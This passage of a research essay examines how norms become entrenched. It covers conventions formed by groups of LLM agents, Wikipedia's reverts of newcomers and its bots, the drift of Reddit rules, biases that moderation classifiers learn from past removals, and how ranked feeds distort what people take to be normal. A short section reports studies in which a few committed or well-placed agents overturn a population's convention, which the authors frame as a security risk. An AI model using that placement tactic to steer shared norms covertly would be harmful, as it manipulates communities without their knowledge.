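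With three of the four models tested, a group agreed on one letter within about 15 rounds of 24 pairings each. Groups chose some letters far more often than others, even with models that showed no preference on their first move.

A version with two letters, Q and M, shows where this collective bias came from. Agents run by Meta's Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time on their first move, which is consistent with chance. A developer who tested a single agent on that move would therefore have found no bias. By their third move, the agents chose M 56.3% of the time, because they responded differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M in 85% of cases, but one with the letters reversed chose Q in only 45%. Matches on M then reinforced the difference.

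In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) extended the test to pairs of socially loaded words. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". For "her" and "his", groups settled on "her" with two models and on "his" with two others, although the individual agents had nearly identical preferences.

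Larger groups were also more predictable. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Anagnou and Salge argue that such a result no longer counts as a norm, because separate communities in similar conditions can no longer arrive at different ones. Communities that rely on many copies of one model to coordinate could therefore lose the variety of norms they need for comparison.

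Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily agents abandon a convention. They let a group settle on one of two letters, then added committed agents that always used the other. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% with one model to 67% with another, compared with about a quarter in Centola and colleagues' human groups. Conventions that a model favoured took more of them to overturn. With Llama 3.1, groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

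The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention depends on their positions in the network. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents in a network where a few had many contacts and most had few. The median share needed was 3% if the committed agents had the most contacts, 16% if they were placed at random, and 35% if they had the fewest. Passaro and colleagues treat this mainly as a security problem, because an attacker could overturn a useful convention through a few well-placed agents. Reformers could overturn a harmful one the same way.

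Barrie and Törnberg argued that agreement in these games was trivial because agents repeat whatever last produced a match, and that the models might recognise the game from their training data. In their 2025 reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that every model they questioned answered that it was playing with one partner. If agents had stuck to their first successful letter, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would never have agreed. If the models had merely been reproducing a game from their training data, committed agents could not have changed the outcome.

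That reply answers the charge of memorisation fairly well, but Anagnou and Salge make a different objection. The experimenters told the agents to maximise points and awarded points for matching, so the results show that agents can maintain a convention when somebody gives them a reason to. The results don't show which norms agents would form in ordinary use, where an agent might have instructions to get its owner a good deal while also trying to help the other side.

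The exact percentages may not hold for newer models or different settings. The models in these three experiments date from early 2025 or before, and *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, a 2026 study of a similar game, found that agents ranged from permissive to conservative listeners depending on the model and how much randomness its settings allowed.

The games also do not model harm. Both letters were worth the same, so no group was stuck with a worse convention, and no agent had to give up anything of value to comply. Even so, the large differences between models matter for a community that wants to change. In Passaro and colleagues' simulations, some conventions collapsed without any committed agents, while others survived until at least 95% of the population was committed to the alternative. If agents like these did much of a community's work,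 the difficulty of dropping a harmful norm could depend heavily on whether the underlying model was biased towards it.

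## Content moderation on Wikipedia and Reddit

People on Wikipedia and Reddit, unlike the agents in the letter games, can lose their work, and sometimes their place in the community, when others decide they have broken a norm. Volunteers on both sites have enforced norms with the help of software for well over a decade. They have also left public records of what people wrote, what others removed and how the written rules changed.

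### Wikipedia's lost newcomers

Almost anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, and any other editor can revert the edit to restore the earlier version. Reverting protects articles, but it is also a sanction on newcomers whose work is removed. The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia (people who made at least five edits a month) grew to 56,400 in March 2007, then began a long decline. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) examined whether the community had been driving newcomers away in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*.

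More reverts could mean more vandals. To check, Halfaker and colleagues drew 100 new accounts from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Five raters, three of them Wikipedia volunteers, reviewed each newcomer's first editing session without seeing the date. They sorted the newcomers into four groups: vandals, people who did damage for fun, people who meant well but did poor work, and people who did valuable work. The raters often disagreed about the exact category, but 94% of ratings matched the group's view on whether a newcomer meant well, so the researchers used that simpler distinction.

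A newcomer "survived" by editing again between two and six months after the first session. Among the well-meaning newcomers, a lot changed within a year:

| Well-meaning newcomers | First half of 2006 | First half of 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an edit reverted in their first session | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Survived | 25.6% | 11.7% |

The percentages are based on few people. About 80 of the 100 newcomers in each half-year meant well, so the table reflects roughly nine more people with a reverted edit and twelve fewer who stayed. The sizes of these changes are therefore imprecise, but survival did not recover in later years. A decline in newcomers' intentions cannot explain the changes, because the well-meaning share had already fallen from 92% to 80% between early 2005 and early 2006 and stayed fairly steady after that.

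Halfaker and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how a first-session revert related to survival among all 1,708 well-meaning newcomers in the sample. They controlled for the year, the number of edits in the session, whether anyone deleted the newcomer's work, and whether anyone sent the newcomer a message. A revert was associated with 39% lower odds of survival. A newcomer with a 25% chance of staying without a revert would have about a 17% chance with one.

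The link between reverts and newcomers leaving is a correlation. Well-meaning newcomers who do worse work may be more likely both to have their edits reverted and to lose interest. Later newcomers were also less likely to keep editing even when nobody reverted them, so rejection can explain only part of the decline.

### Bots, queues and unanswered replies

Much of Wikipedia's enforcement software dates from the same years. In 2006, an administrator built a bot to stop a coordinated group from inserting the name of the cartoon character Squidward into articles. By 2012 its best-known successor, ClueBot NG, used machine learning to revert more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, typically within five seconds. Other tools left the decision to a person but made it faster. Twinkle adds buttons to the ordinary web page, and Huggle queues suspicious edits for its user to approve or revert with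 a click.

In the regression, a revert made with any of these tools was associated with a further drop in survival. The newcomer whose chance had fallen from 25% to 17% would have only about a 2% chance if the revert was made with a tool. But this estimate is very uncertain (*p* = 0.047), and the chance could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 16%. The effect is clearer in a random sample of 100,000 newcomers, where a tool-assisted revert roughly halved the odds of survival again, but that sample includes the vandals.

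The tools also differed in what happened when a newcomer objected. By custom, an editor who disagrees with a revert raises it on the article's discussion page, and the person who made the revert replies there. Halfaker and colleagues counted how often experienced editors answered newcomers within a week:

| How the experienced editor made the revert | Share of newcomers' posts answered |
|---|---|
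| By hand | 67% in 2005, 56% in 2010 |
| With Twinkle | 53% |
| With Rollback, a feature for undoing edits in bulk | About 30% |
| With Huggle | 7% |

After a bot reverted their edits, 918 newcomers tried to start a discussion. The major bots never replied because nobody had programmed them to.

Twinkle users answered nearly as often as people who worked by hand, so software doesn't have to keep editors from replying. Huggle's queue gives its users a reason to move on to the next case, but there may be other reasons why they answered less often. Huggle shows them edits that already look like vandalism, and people who choose a fast tool may be less inclined to talk.

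Those unanswered posts matter for entrenchment because an objection is one of the few signs that a rule may be wrong or misapplied. Halfaker and colleagues had the impression that most rejections of well-meaning newcomers came from misunderstandings about the community's norms. They also suspected that tools offering only "accept" or "reject" discouraged people from keeping the useful part of a clumsy edit and repairing the rest.

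Still, the stricter standard came from people rather than the software. In 2006 Jimmy Wales, one of Wikipedia's founders, urged editors to care more about quality than quantity. The community had also tightened its rules on biographies after a hoax article linked the journalist John Seigenthaler to an assassination. Tools accounted for none of the reverts of well-meaning newcomers at the start of 2006 and 40% in 2010, so people were still making most of them by hand.

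The community also had good reason to become stricter. Hill and Shaw (2020), in *Wikipedia and the End of Open Collaboration*, show that damaging edits rose from about 5% of all edits in 2001–2004 to around 30% in 2007, or at least 20,000 a day. They regard the closing of the community as a reaction to a real threat. This is compatible with the newcomer data, because measures against real vandalism can also catch people who meant no harm. Halfaker and colleagues think that quality would probably have suffered without the tools.

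Making the site friendlier has not easily reversed the losses. *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (2023) reports an experiment on 27 Wikipedias in other languages that gave newcomers a personal start page with suggested tasks. According to *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship* (2026), the experiment covered 244,060 newcomers, and those given the page were slightly more likely to make a first edit but no more likely to stay.

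### Written norms that stopped changing

Wikipedia's editors write their norms on pages that other editors can change. Policies and guidelines are binding, while essays only give advice. In 2005 the community introduced a formal process for proposing new policies. Editors made 217 proposals that year, and 27 (12%) succeeded. In 2006 they made 348, and 24 (7%) succeeded. After that the success rate stayed at about 7.5%, but the number of proposals fell every year, to 16 in 2011.

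The long slowdown after 2006 happened because people proposed less, not because a larger share of proposals was refused. People may have given up, or the existing policies may already have covered most of what the community needed. The proposal counts are consistent with either explanation.

Edits to existing norm pages provide better evidence of hardening. Halfaker and colleagues analysed 120,535 of these edits and found that reverts became more likely over the years, and that newer editors' changes were more likely to be removed. On essays, which nobody has to follow, reverts barely became more likely over time, so newer editors had the most freedom there. Many of them used it, and in 2006 more than a fifth of new essays had begun as failed policy proposals.

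Wikipedia may also have lost potential reformers, as the forum in the earlier example did when its dissenters quit. If people who found Wikipedia's norms unwelcoming left within weeks, the editors who later discussed those norms would mostly have been people who tolerated them. No one has measured how many of the newcomers who left would have wanted different rules.

In *The Evolution of Wikipedia's Norm Network*, Heaberlin and DeDeo (2016) mapped 1,976 pages about norms on the English Wikipedia and the 17,235 links between them. They measured each page's centrality, roughly the chance that someone clicking links at random would land on it. For pages that existed in 2001, centrality that year had a correlation of 0.87 with centrality in 2015. The 20 most central pages all existed by the end of 2006, and editors had created most of them before 2004, when the community was less than 3% of its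 later peak size.

A small group of early members wrote the norms that tens of thousands of later editors inherited. Heaberlin and DeDeo offer several explanations. The early norms may have worked well or attracted people who already agreed with them. They may also have suited the founders better than later editors. For example, if the first editors were mostly students with flexible hours, they might have developed norms that favour people who can answer criticism in short, rapid bursts.

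Age alone did not make a page central, since many early pages remained obscure. Links between pages are also a poor guide to what editors do. Editors created "Assume good faith", which asks them to presume that others mean well, in 2004. Two years later they began reverting far more well-meaning newcomers, yet the page was the eleventh most central in 2015. A system that learned norms only from the links would miss this change in practice.

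### The same pattern with hardly any bots

Wikipedia is an unusual site, and its decline began as Facebook was becoming popular. In 2018, in *Revisiting "The Rise and Decline" in a Population of Peer Production Projects*, TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill repeated much of the Wikipedia analysis on more than 700 wikis hosted by Wikia (now Fandom), on subjects ranging from video games to fictional history. Because the wikis had started in different years, the researchers could separate the effect of a wiki's age from the effect of wider changes on the internet.

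| Finding on Wikipedia | Result on the Wikia wikis |
|---|---|
| Active editors rise, then decline | Replicated, with growth lasting three to four years |
| Newcomers are less likely to stay after a revert | Replicated, with an effect of similar size |
| Changes to norm pages meet more reverts as the site ages | Replicated, except on wikis that made little use of such pages |
| Newer editors' changes to norm pages meet more reverts | Replicated |
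| A revert by a tool does more harm than one by hand | Inconclusive, because bots reverted too few newcomers |
| Users of fast tools answer newcomers less often | Not tested |
| Binding rules harden more than essays do | Not tested, because the wikis don't label them |

The Community Data Science Collective's *Revisiting the ‘Rise and Decline’* (2018) also had no hand-coded sample of well-meaning newcomers, partly because the researchers could not read many of the languages. The paper warns against drawing causal conclusions and adds that existing research, including this study, does not explain the life cycle satisfactorily.

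The lack of bots prevented a test of what automated reverts do, but norms still hardened on hundreds of wikis where machines did very little of the enforcing, so automation can't be necessary for this kind of entrenchment. Automation might still make it worse, as the Huggle figures suggest, but Wikipedia had more vandalism, more editors and more tools all at once, and nobody has separated their effects.

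### Twelve years of rules on Reddit

Reddit consists of forums called subreddits, each with volunteer moderators who write its rules. In *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*, Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026) collected 10,183 archived copies of the rule pages of 2,281 subreddits, dating from 2011 to July 2023. They used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to assign each rule to one of twelve categories, such as spam or harassment. They grouped the subreddits into seven types of regime, from communities with hardly any rules to strictly regulated ones.

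Subreddits moved to a heavier regime from one month to the next 1,160 times and to a lighter one 796 times. Later communities also started with more rules. In 2011–2013, between 37% and 51% of the subreddits entering the archive had minimal rules, but by 2020 most of those entering had a ready-made set.

Van Koevering and colleagues overstate this drift when they call it irreversible, because 41% of the moves went the other way. They acknowledge that such moves are far from rare. They also counted 2,691 times when at least half of the mix of rule categories changed between one archived copy and the next, and 504 times when all the rules disappeared. Only 52% of the rewrites increased the number of rules.

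Some of this movement is probably an artefact. The language model agreed with the majority of human coders on 67% of rules, about as well as the coders agreed with each other, but each mistake can make a community appear to switch regimes. These mistakes produce false moves in both directions, so the true imbalance could be larger than three to two. The archive also averages only four or five copies per subreddit, and several small edits between two copies would look like one big rewrite.

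The evidence that subreddits become stricter as they age is mixed. Older subreddits were slower to adopt specialised rules, such as those on spam, voting and hate speech, but quicker to adopt rules against off-topic posts and more likely to move into the strictest regime. All of these effects were small. Size was a much more consistent predictor, since larger communities were more likely to adopt every type of rule. Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, found the same relationship in 5,225 subreddits, where the smallest had about four rules on average and the largest about nine.

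Having more rules isn't necessarily bad for a community. Leibmann and colleagues used a language model to classify members' comments on how moderators ran their subreddits. After moderators added a rule, the positive share of these comments rose by 0.6 percentage points and the negative share fell by 0.8, though both effects faded after about six months. These results give little reason to think members disliked the new rules, but they don't show what happened to people who left.

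Moderators also adopt rules for reasons unrelated to any problem in their community. For *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities*, Kiene, Hwang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 40 leaders of subreddits, wikis and small social networks, and found that some rules were meant to make a community look legitimate to others. Whether leaders changed a rule depended partly on how much time they had and whether members could give feedback. An automated filter could save moderators time, but it could also reduce feedback by removing posts that would have started a discussion.

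None of this is evidence that AI hardened Reddit's rules, since the data end in July 2023 and growth, site redesigns and moderators who run several subreddits can account for much of the drift. After Reddit banned a number of communities in June 2020, subreddits became less likely to copy one another's rules against hate speech and harassment. Van Koevering and colleagues think this happened because the company had taken over policing such behavior. In the model of leaving a norm, this would be a case where a rise in the central sanction *m* reduces the local one, *h*.

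### What filters learn from removed comments

A subreddit's norms consist of its written rules and what its moderators remove in practice. Researchers have trained classifiers on these removal decisions for years. Crossmod, a 2019 system, learned from removals across many subreddits and flagged comments for human moderators.

*Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) used such classifiers to identify the unwritten criteria that moderators apply. The researchers trained a separate model for each of 100 large subreddits, on data that included about 2.8 million comments moderators had removed in 2016 and 2017. During training, each model splits a comment into two pieces, scores each piece and adds the scores to predict whether moderators removed the comment. After training, it can score a short phrase by itself, so researchers can list the phrases that most strongly predict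 removal in each subreddit.

The researchers compared several models using F1, which combines the share of removed comments a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect model scores 1.

| Model | What it had to go on | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, a small language model | The subreddit's past removals | 0.81 |
| The phrase-scoring model | The subreddit's past removals | 0.80 |
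| ChatGPT | The subreddit's name | 0.70 |
| ChatGPT | The subreddit's name and written rules | 0.68 |
| ChatGPT | Only the comment | 0.56 |

Giving ChatGPT the written rules did not help on average. It helped in some communities, such as one about fantasy football, where ChatGPT's score rose from 0.32 to 0.48, but a model trained on past removals scored 0.82 there. Newer language models would probably do better, but even a model that understood the rules perfectly would miss criteria that nobody had written down.

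A filter trained on removals may also learn something that was never a norm. Kim and colleagues found that the word "mod", short for moderator, strongly predicted removal in many subreddits. In 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the data that contained it. The researchers had chatbots write 50 comments that mentioned moderators without criticising them, and ran these through the classifiers for 60 subreddits. Sixteen of the classifiers flagged all 50 comments.

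The real removal rate was probably much lower. The dataset contained equal numbers of removed and surviving comments, but moderators remove only about 5% of comments on Reddit. A rate of 90% in balanced data corresponds to roughly 32% on the site. Leibmann and colleagues also found about 1.5 million negative posts and comments about how moderators ran their communities, so people do criticise moderators openly.

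A filter that removed every mention of moderators would be unusually effective at entrenching a community's other norms. Members who want to change a rule usually have to talk about the people who enforce it, and the filter would hide those comments, so moderators would hear fewer complaints.

Old removals also reflect the concerns of their time. In the 2016–17 data, the word "Trump" predicted removal in most subreddits, and "Russian" was a very strong predictor in the main politics forum, where users were accusing one another of being Russian spies.

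### How a group's disadvantage gets into a filter

A filter can also learn its moderators' prejudices, or their unfamiliarity with how other people write. Suppose two groups, each with its own dialect, post 1,000 comments apiece, and 50 of each group's comments are abusive. The moderators speak only the first group's dialect. They remove all the abuse, but they also misread and remove 10 harmless comments from the first group and 40 from the second. Their records therefore contain 60 removals for the first group and 90 for the second.

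Suppose moderators removed 150 comments, of which 100 were abusive and 50 were removed by mistake. A classifier that copies these decisions exactly gets a perfect F1 score of 1 when tested against them. A classifier that removes only the 100 abusive comments is fairer and more accurate, but it scores 0.8 because the 50 comments it leaves up count as errors. Developers who chose the model with the higher score would therefore choose the biased one.

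In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined data commonly used to train hate-speech filters and found that annotators' ratings of how toxic a tweet was correlated with features of African American English. Models trained on these ratings were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in that dialect. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in, so at least part of the problem lay in how people had read the tweets.

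Filters can react to who a comment is about as well as to how its author writes. Kim and colleagues found that the phrase "Asian man" had an average removal score of 0.68 out of 1, and a score of 0.96 in a forum about video games. The phrase is not an insult, but it may often have appeared in insulting comments. Kim and colleagues stress that a high score does not mean moderators remove every comment containing a phrase. But a filter that relied heavily on such phrases could still remove comments in which people describe themselves.

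A norm that treats one group's ordinary speech as rude is more unjust than inefficient, so a poll of the whole community could endorse a filter that enforces it. The people with the best reason to object would also have the most trouble posting their objections, because the filter would be more likely to block what they write.

### How much moderation language models do

Automated moderation was routine long before chatbots. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025) describes Reddit's AutoModerator tool. It looks for patterns that each community's moderators choose, such as particular words, and removes matching posts or sends them to a queue. Volunteers decide what to do with the posts in the queue, which also include those that members report. Facebook and TikTok instead rely mainly on large-scale automated flagging and paid reviewers, who apply one set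 of standards to everybody.

It is well established that platforms rely heavily on automation to moderate content, but less clear how much of this work large language models do in 2026. Meta, which owns Facebook, announced in January 2025 that it had started using language models to give a second opinion on some content before it took action, but did not say how much content this covered. The European Union's Digital Services Act makes platforms report whether they used automation in each decision to restrict content, but a simple keyword filter and a language model can fall into the same category in these reports.

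Reddit's volunteer moderators still use information that a filter often lacks. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan surveyed 110 moderators of more than 400 subreddits. Most said they regularly left the moderation queue to read the surrounding conversation or check the user's history and earlier penalties. Kim and colleagues' classifiers used only the comment itself. A language model could be given the whole thread, which might prevent some mistakes, such as classifying a joke between friends as an insult.

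However, more context would not settle which norm the model should apply. If a platform adjusts the model to match past removals, the model will learn the moderators' unwritten criteria along with their errors. If the platform instead has the model follow the written rules strictly, the model may start enforcing rules that the moderators had quietly stopped applying.

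## How recommender systems shape what people take to be normal

A recommender system can hide posts almost as well as a moderation filter that removes them, by ranking them so low that hardly anyone scrolls that far. It can therefore sustain a norm without punishing anybody. The posts at the top influence what readers believe other people do and approve of. They also get the largest audience, which rewards the people who wrote them.

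Large platforms mostly rank posts by engagement, showing first the ones they predict a user will react to. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of reaction to each tweet, such as retweeting it, replying to it or lingering on it for at least two minutes. A tweet can score highly on all of these and still be unlike anything most users would write.

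### A tenth of the members and half of the feed

In a hypothetical political forum with 1,000 members, 100 members write hostile posts about the other party, and those posts fill half of everyone's feed. A new member correctly estimates at first that 10% of members are hostile, and is as confident as if they had read 40 posts, 4 of them hostile. The new member then assumes that each post in the feed comes from a randomly chosen member. After reading *n* posts, their estimate of the hostile share is (4 + *n*/2)/(40 + *n*).

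| Posts read in the feed | Estimated share of hostile members |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 20 | 23% |
| 60 | 34% |
| 200 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 48% |

Reading more of the feed makes a reader's estimate of how many members are hostile less accurate. The feed has multiplied the odds of meeting a hostile member by nine, from 1:9 (10%) to 1:1 (50%). A reader who knew this could correct for it, but one who guessed that the feed had only tripled the odds would still estimate that 25% of members are hostile.

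Ranking may not cause all of the ninefold exaggeration. If hostile members post three times as often as the others, they write 300 of every 1,200 posts, so even a chronological feed would be 25% hostile. Switching off the ranking would then lower the newcomer's estimate to 25%, not to 10%.

The newcomer also learns what others seem to approve of. Suppose 2% of the people who see a post like it, whether it is hostile or civil. A civil post that reaches 100 people gets 2 likes, while a hostile one that reaches 900 gets 18. The hostile post looks far more popular, although the same proportion of viewers liked it.

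These beliefs can move a norm's tipping point. Suppose hostility is the forum's norm, and members who stay civil look disloyal. As in the earlier model, leaving the norm is worth 2 and a lone leaver faces disapproval worth 3, so the norm should tip once a third of members have left. But if members judge the likely disapproval from a feed that over-represents hostile members ninefold, the norm doesn't tip until about 82% have left. When 80% have left, the remaining 20% still fill 69% of the feed. Members then expect disapproval of about 2.1, which outweighs the benefit of leaving, although the actual disapproval is only 0.6.

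If the ranking over-represents the dissenters ninefold instead, the tipping point falls to about 5%. So the same kind of ranking can preserve a norm or bring it down, depending on whose posts draw more reactions. Both figures are extreme because the calculation assumes that everybody treats the feed as representative and nobody learns the real sanction from experience.

### How wrong people are about one another

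In their review *Inside the funhouse mirror factory*, Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel (2024) argue that norms on social media are often more extreme than norms offline, and that people who mistake one for the other fall into pluralistic ignorance. They cite a figure that a toxic 3% of accounts produce 33% of all content. Even before any ranking, the odds that a post comes from one of these accounts are therefore about 16 times what they would be if every account posted equally, though not everything these accounts post is toxic.

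As the forum example predicts, people overestimate how many users post harmful content. ScienceBlog reports surveys in which Angela Lee, Eric Neumann and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American adults about other social media users. Respondents thought that about 43% of Reddit users had posted severely toxic comments, but the platform's data put the figure at 3%. They also thought that 47% of Facebook users had shared false news, when the actual figure was about 8.5%. The surveys can't show how much of this error comes from feeds, because people may overestimate small percentages on any subject.

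Readers also misjudge individual posts. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked people who had just posted on Twitter how outraged they were, then asked observers to judge those posts. Observers saw more outrage than the posters had reported. According to an abstract for a talk by Brady, follow-up experiments found that such errors also led people to overestimate a whole group's outrage and how acceptable hostility was within it. Even a feed that showed a representative sample of posts would therefore leave some distortion.

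The most direct test of ranking is *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), an experiment led by William Brady on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds for its users. For eight weeks around the 2024 American election, 2,000 Democrats and Republicans used one of three randomly assigned feeds. One ranked posts by engagement, another showed them in chronological order, and the third, called "diversified extremity", gave less weight to the most politically extreme users. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*, the third feed did not moderate controversial content or select for a range of political views.

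The weekly surveys came close to measuring both kinds of expectation that Bicchieri describes. Participants estimated what percentage of Bluesky's content was toxic political material, which is an empirical expectation. They also rated how appropriate other users would find it for them to post such material, which is a normative expectation.

Northwestern University (2026) reports an experiment in which the engagement feed increased outrage and political content and made users worse at perceiving the platform's norms. MediaCat gives a baseline from about 20 million posts, of which almost a quarter were political and around 6% were toxic. Because the researchers assigned the ranking at random, the experiment supports a causal claim that the surveys cannot. It shows that ranking changes what people think the norm is, but not whether they then help sustain that norm.

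### Likes as a reward for outrage

Ranking also affects behaviour by determining how many people see a post and can like it. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. They trained a classifier to recognise moral outrage, then tested whether users who got more likes and shares for expressing outrage one day expressed more of it the next. They adjusted for each user's follower count, tweeting frequency and feedback on other tweets.

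Doubling a user's usual likes and shares on an outraged tweet, from 5 to 10 for example, predicted 2–3% more outrage from that user the next day. The effect is small, and it was even smaller for people who had been tweeting longer. It is also a correlation, and people who express a lot of outrage may choose to follow angrier accounts.

Two experiments with 240 people in a simulated Twitter tested whether seeing outrage causes people to express it. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from their new network. For half of them, 9 of the 12 expressed outrage, and for the others none did. Everyone then made 30 choices between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, trying to collect as many likes as possible. The 12 tweets were enough to teach participants a norm. On the first choice, before anyone had received a like, people who had seen the outraged feed favoured outrage by odds of about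 5 to 1, while the others favoured the neutral tweet by about 1.7 to 1.

In the first experiment, outraged tweets got more likes on average in both groups, and people who started with the neutral feed gradually learned to post outrage. In the second, the group with the neutral feed got more likes for neutral tweets and learned to post those. So people can also learn restraint from the attention they get, if the platform directs that attention to restrained posts.

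Two other results suggest that an outrage norm, once established, may be hard to undo through rewards. People surrounded by outrage adjusted less to the likes they received, both in the experiments and on Twitter. In both Twitter samples, receiving more likes than expected predicted more outrage, but receiving fewer had no consistent effect. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues suspect that people notice likes more than their absence. Nobody in these studies tried to reverse an established outrage norm, so the idea that rewards establish such a norm more easily than they undo it remains a conjecture.

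### What users say they want

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter was only giving people what they like, as a platform could claim. For each of 806 American users, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Users then rated the tweets in random order, without knowing which set each came from. The table gives the differences between the two sets' ratings in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings normally vary.

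| Users' ratings | Engagement ranking compared with chronological order |
|---|---|
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies, whichever the author opposed | +0.24 |
| Author's anger, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Wish to see more tweets like these, all tweets | +0.06 |
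| Wish to see more tweets like these, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The political tweets the ranking selected were much angrier, and users wanted them less. The comparison used accounts that users already followed, so their choice of whom to follow can't explain the difference.

Milli and colleagues then built a third list from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement list, but largely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents hardly changed. A norm of insulting the other party could therefore persist even if tweets were ranked by stated preferences, because the people who dislike the insults most are their targets.

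This third list drew on only about 20 tweets per user, half of which Twitter had chosen for engagement. With more to choose from, users might have picked civil posts by their opponents. When the researchers broke ties between equally popular tweets in favour of the less hostile one, they greatly reduced hostility without showing users more tweets from their own side.

### A platform its users would rather do without

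Users who dislike their feed could leave, but leaving alone may cost them more than staying. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured this with American college students, using real payments for deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They also asked about a larger deactivation covering all participating students at the same university, and told students truthfully that it would go ahead if two thirds of the university signed up. Their 2023 working paper gives these averages for active users:

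| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user needed to quit alone | $59 | $47 |
| Payment needed if the other participants were quitting too | $40 | $36 |
| Amount a user would pay for everyone, including themselves, to quit | $28 | $10 |
| Users worse off because the platform exists | 64% | 48% |

The average TikTok user would thus be worse off if only they left, but better off if everyone did, like a member of the night-message team. Students in a parallel experiment put a high positive value on map apps, so a general dislike of technology companies doesn't explain the result. Users most often said they stayed for fear of missing out, so the platform can keep them even if nobody disapproves of those who leave.

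TikTok differs from the night-message team, where nobody gains by answering at night again once the whole team has stopped. Even after the other participants had left TikTok, the average student would still want to be paid $40 to stay off it (second row of the table), so students who quit together might return unless something kept them off the app. They may want the payment partly because TikTok would still be full of videos from people outside the university.

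The study shows that participation in a platform can itself be a bad equilibrium. This weakens the argument that people must approve of a feed because they keep scrolling, and it means that people can keep using a platform long after they stop approving of it. However, the study did not examine ranking, and using a platform is not a social norm in Bicchieri's full sense, since students may feel no obligation to be there.

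### Feeds that spread dissent

The same tools can help people abandon a harmful norm. In the Amsterdam door experiment, groups stuck behind door A escaped once a bulletin board showed who was ready to move. A feed can show this to millions of people who have never met. It often does so by spreading outrage, which, as Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues point out, motivates people to punish wrongdoing and to act together for social change. They studied, among other episodes, the 2017 backlash against United Airlines, when footage of a passenger being forcibly removed from an overbooked plane went viral.

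Engagement ranking does not inherently favor existing norms. Posts that break a norm often draw more reactions than posts that follow it, which is how 5% of the forum's members could end one. That is good if the norm is the night-message rule, but not if the norm is useful. If the forum's original norm had been civility, a feed half full of hostile posts would have made it look as though half the members had already abandoned it.

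Much of the research on outrage fits the idea that recommender systems speed up changes in norms at least as well as it fits the idea that they entrench existing ones. If people used to be more restrained with political opponents, and ranking has made hostility seem normal, then ranking has sped up the shift from one norm to another. The newer, harmful norm may become entrenched later, but showing this would require separate evidence.

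### Small effects and lasting ones

Experiments that change people's feeds often find little effect on their attitudes. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and detected no change in their polarization or political attitudes. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues object that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its ranking after the election to reduce misinformation about voter fraud. Part of the study therefore compared chronological feeds with an altered version of the ranked feed.

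More targeted changes have had measurable effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. A language model scored each political post on eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. Flagged posts normally made up about a tenth of the feed. After three days of ordinary use, the extension moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others for a week.

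Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The day after the experiment, those who had seen about 91% fewer flagged posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen 23% more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues say each change is about as large as three years of the long-term trend in American polarization. The estimates are imprecise, and the warming effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Participants did not use X measurably less, and about three quarters noticed no effect on their experience.

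The study measured how people felt about their opponents, not what they thought was normal, and it did not follow them beyond the next day. It also shows how easily an AI system could shift a norm in either direction. Someone could use the same language model to find posts that break with a harmful norm, and the same extension to move those posts out of sight.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that X's ranked feed had effects that lasted after users stopped seeing it. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Some users had to switch feeds and others kept the one they had, so the researchers could measure what happened when ranking began and when it stopped.

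| Change, in percentage points | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
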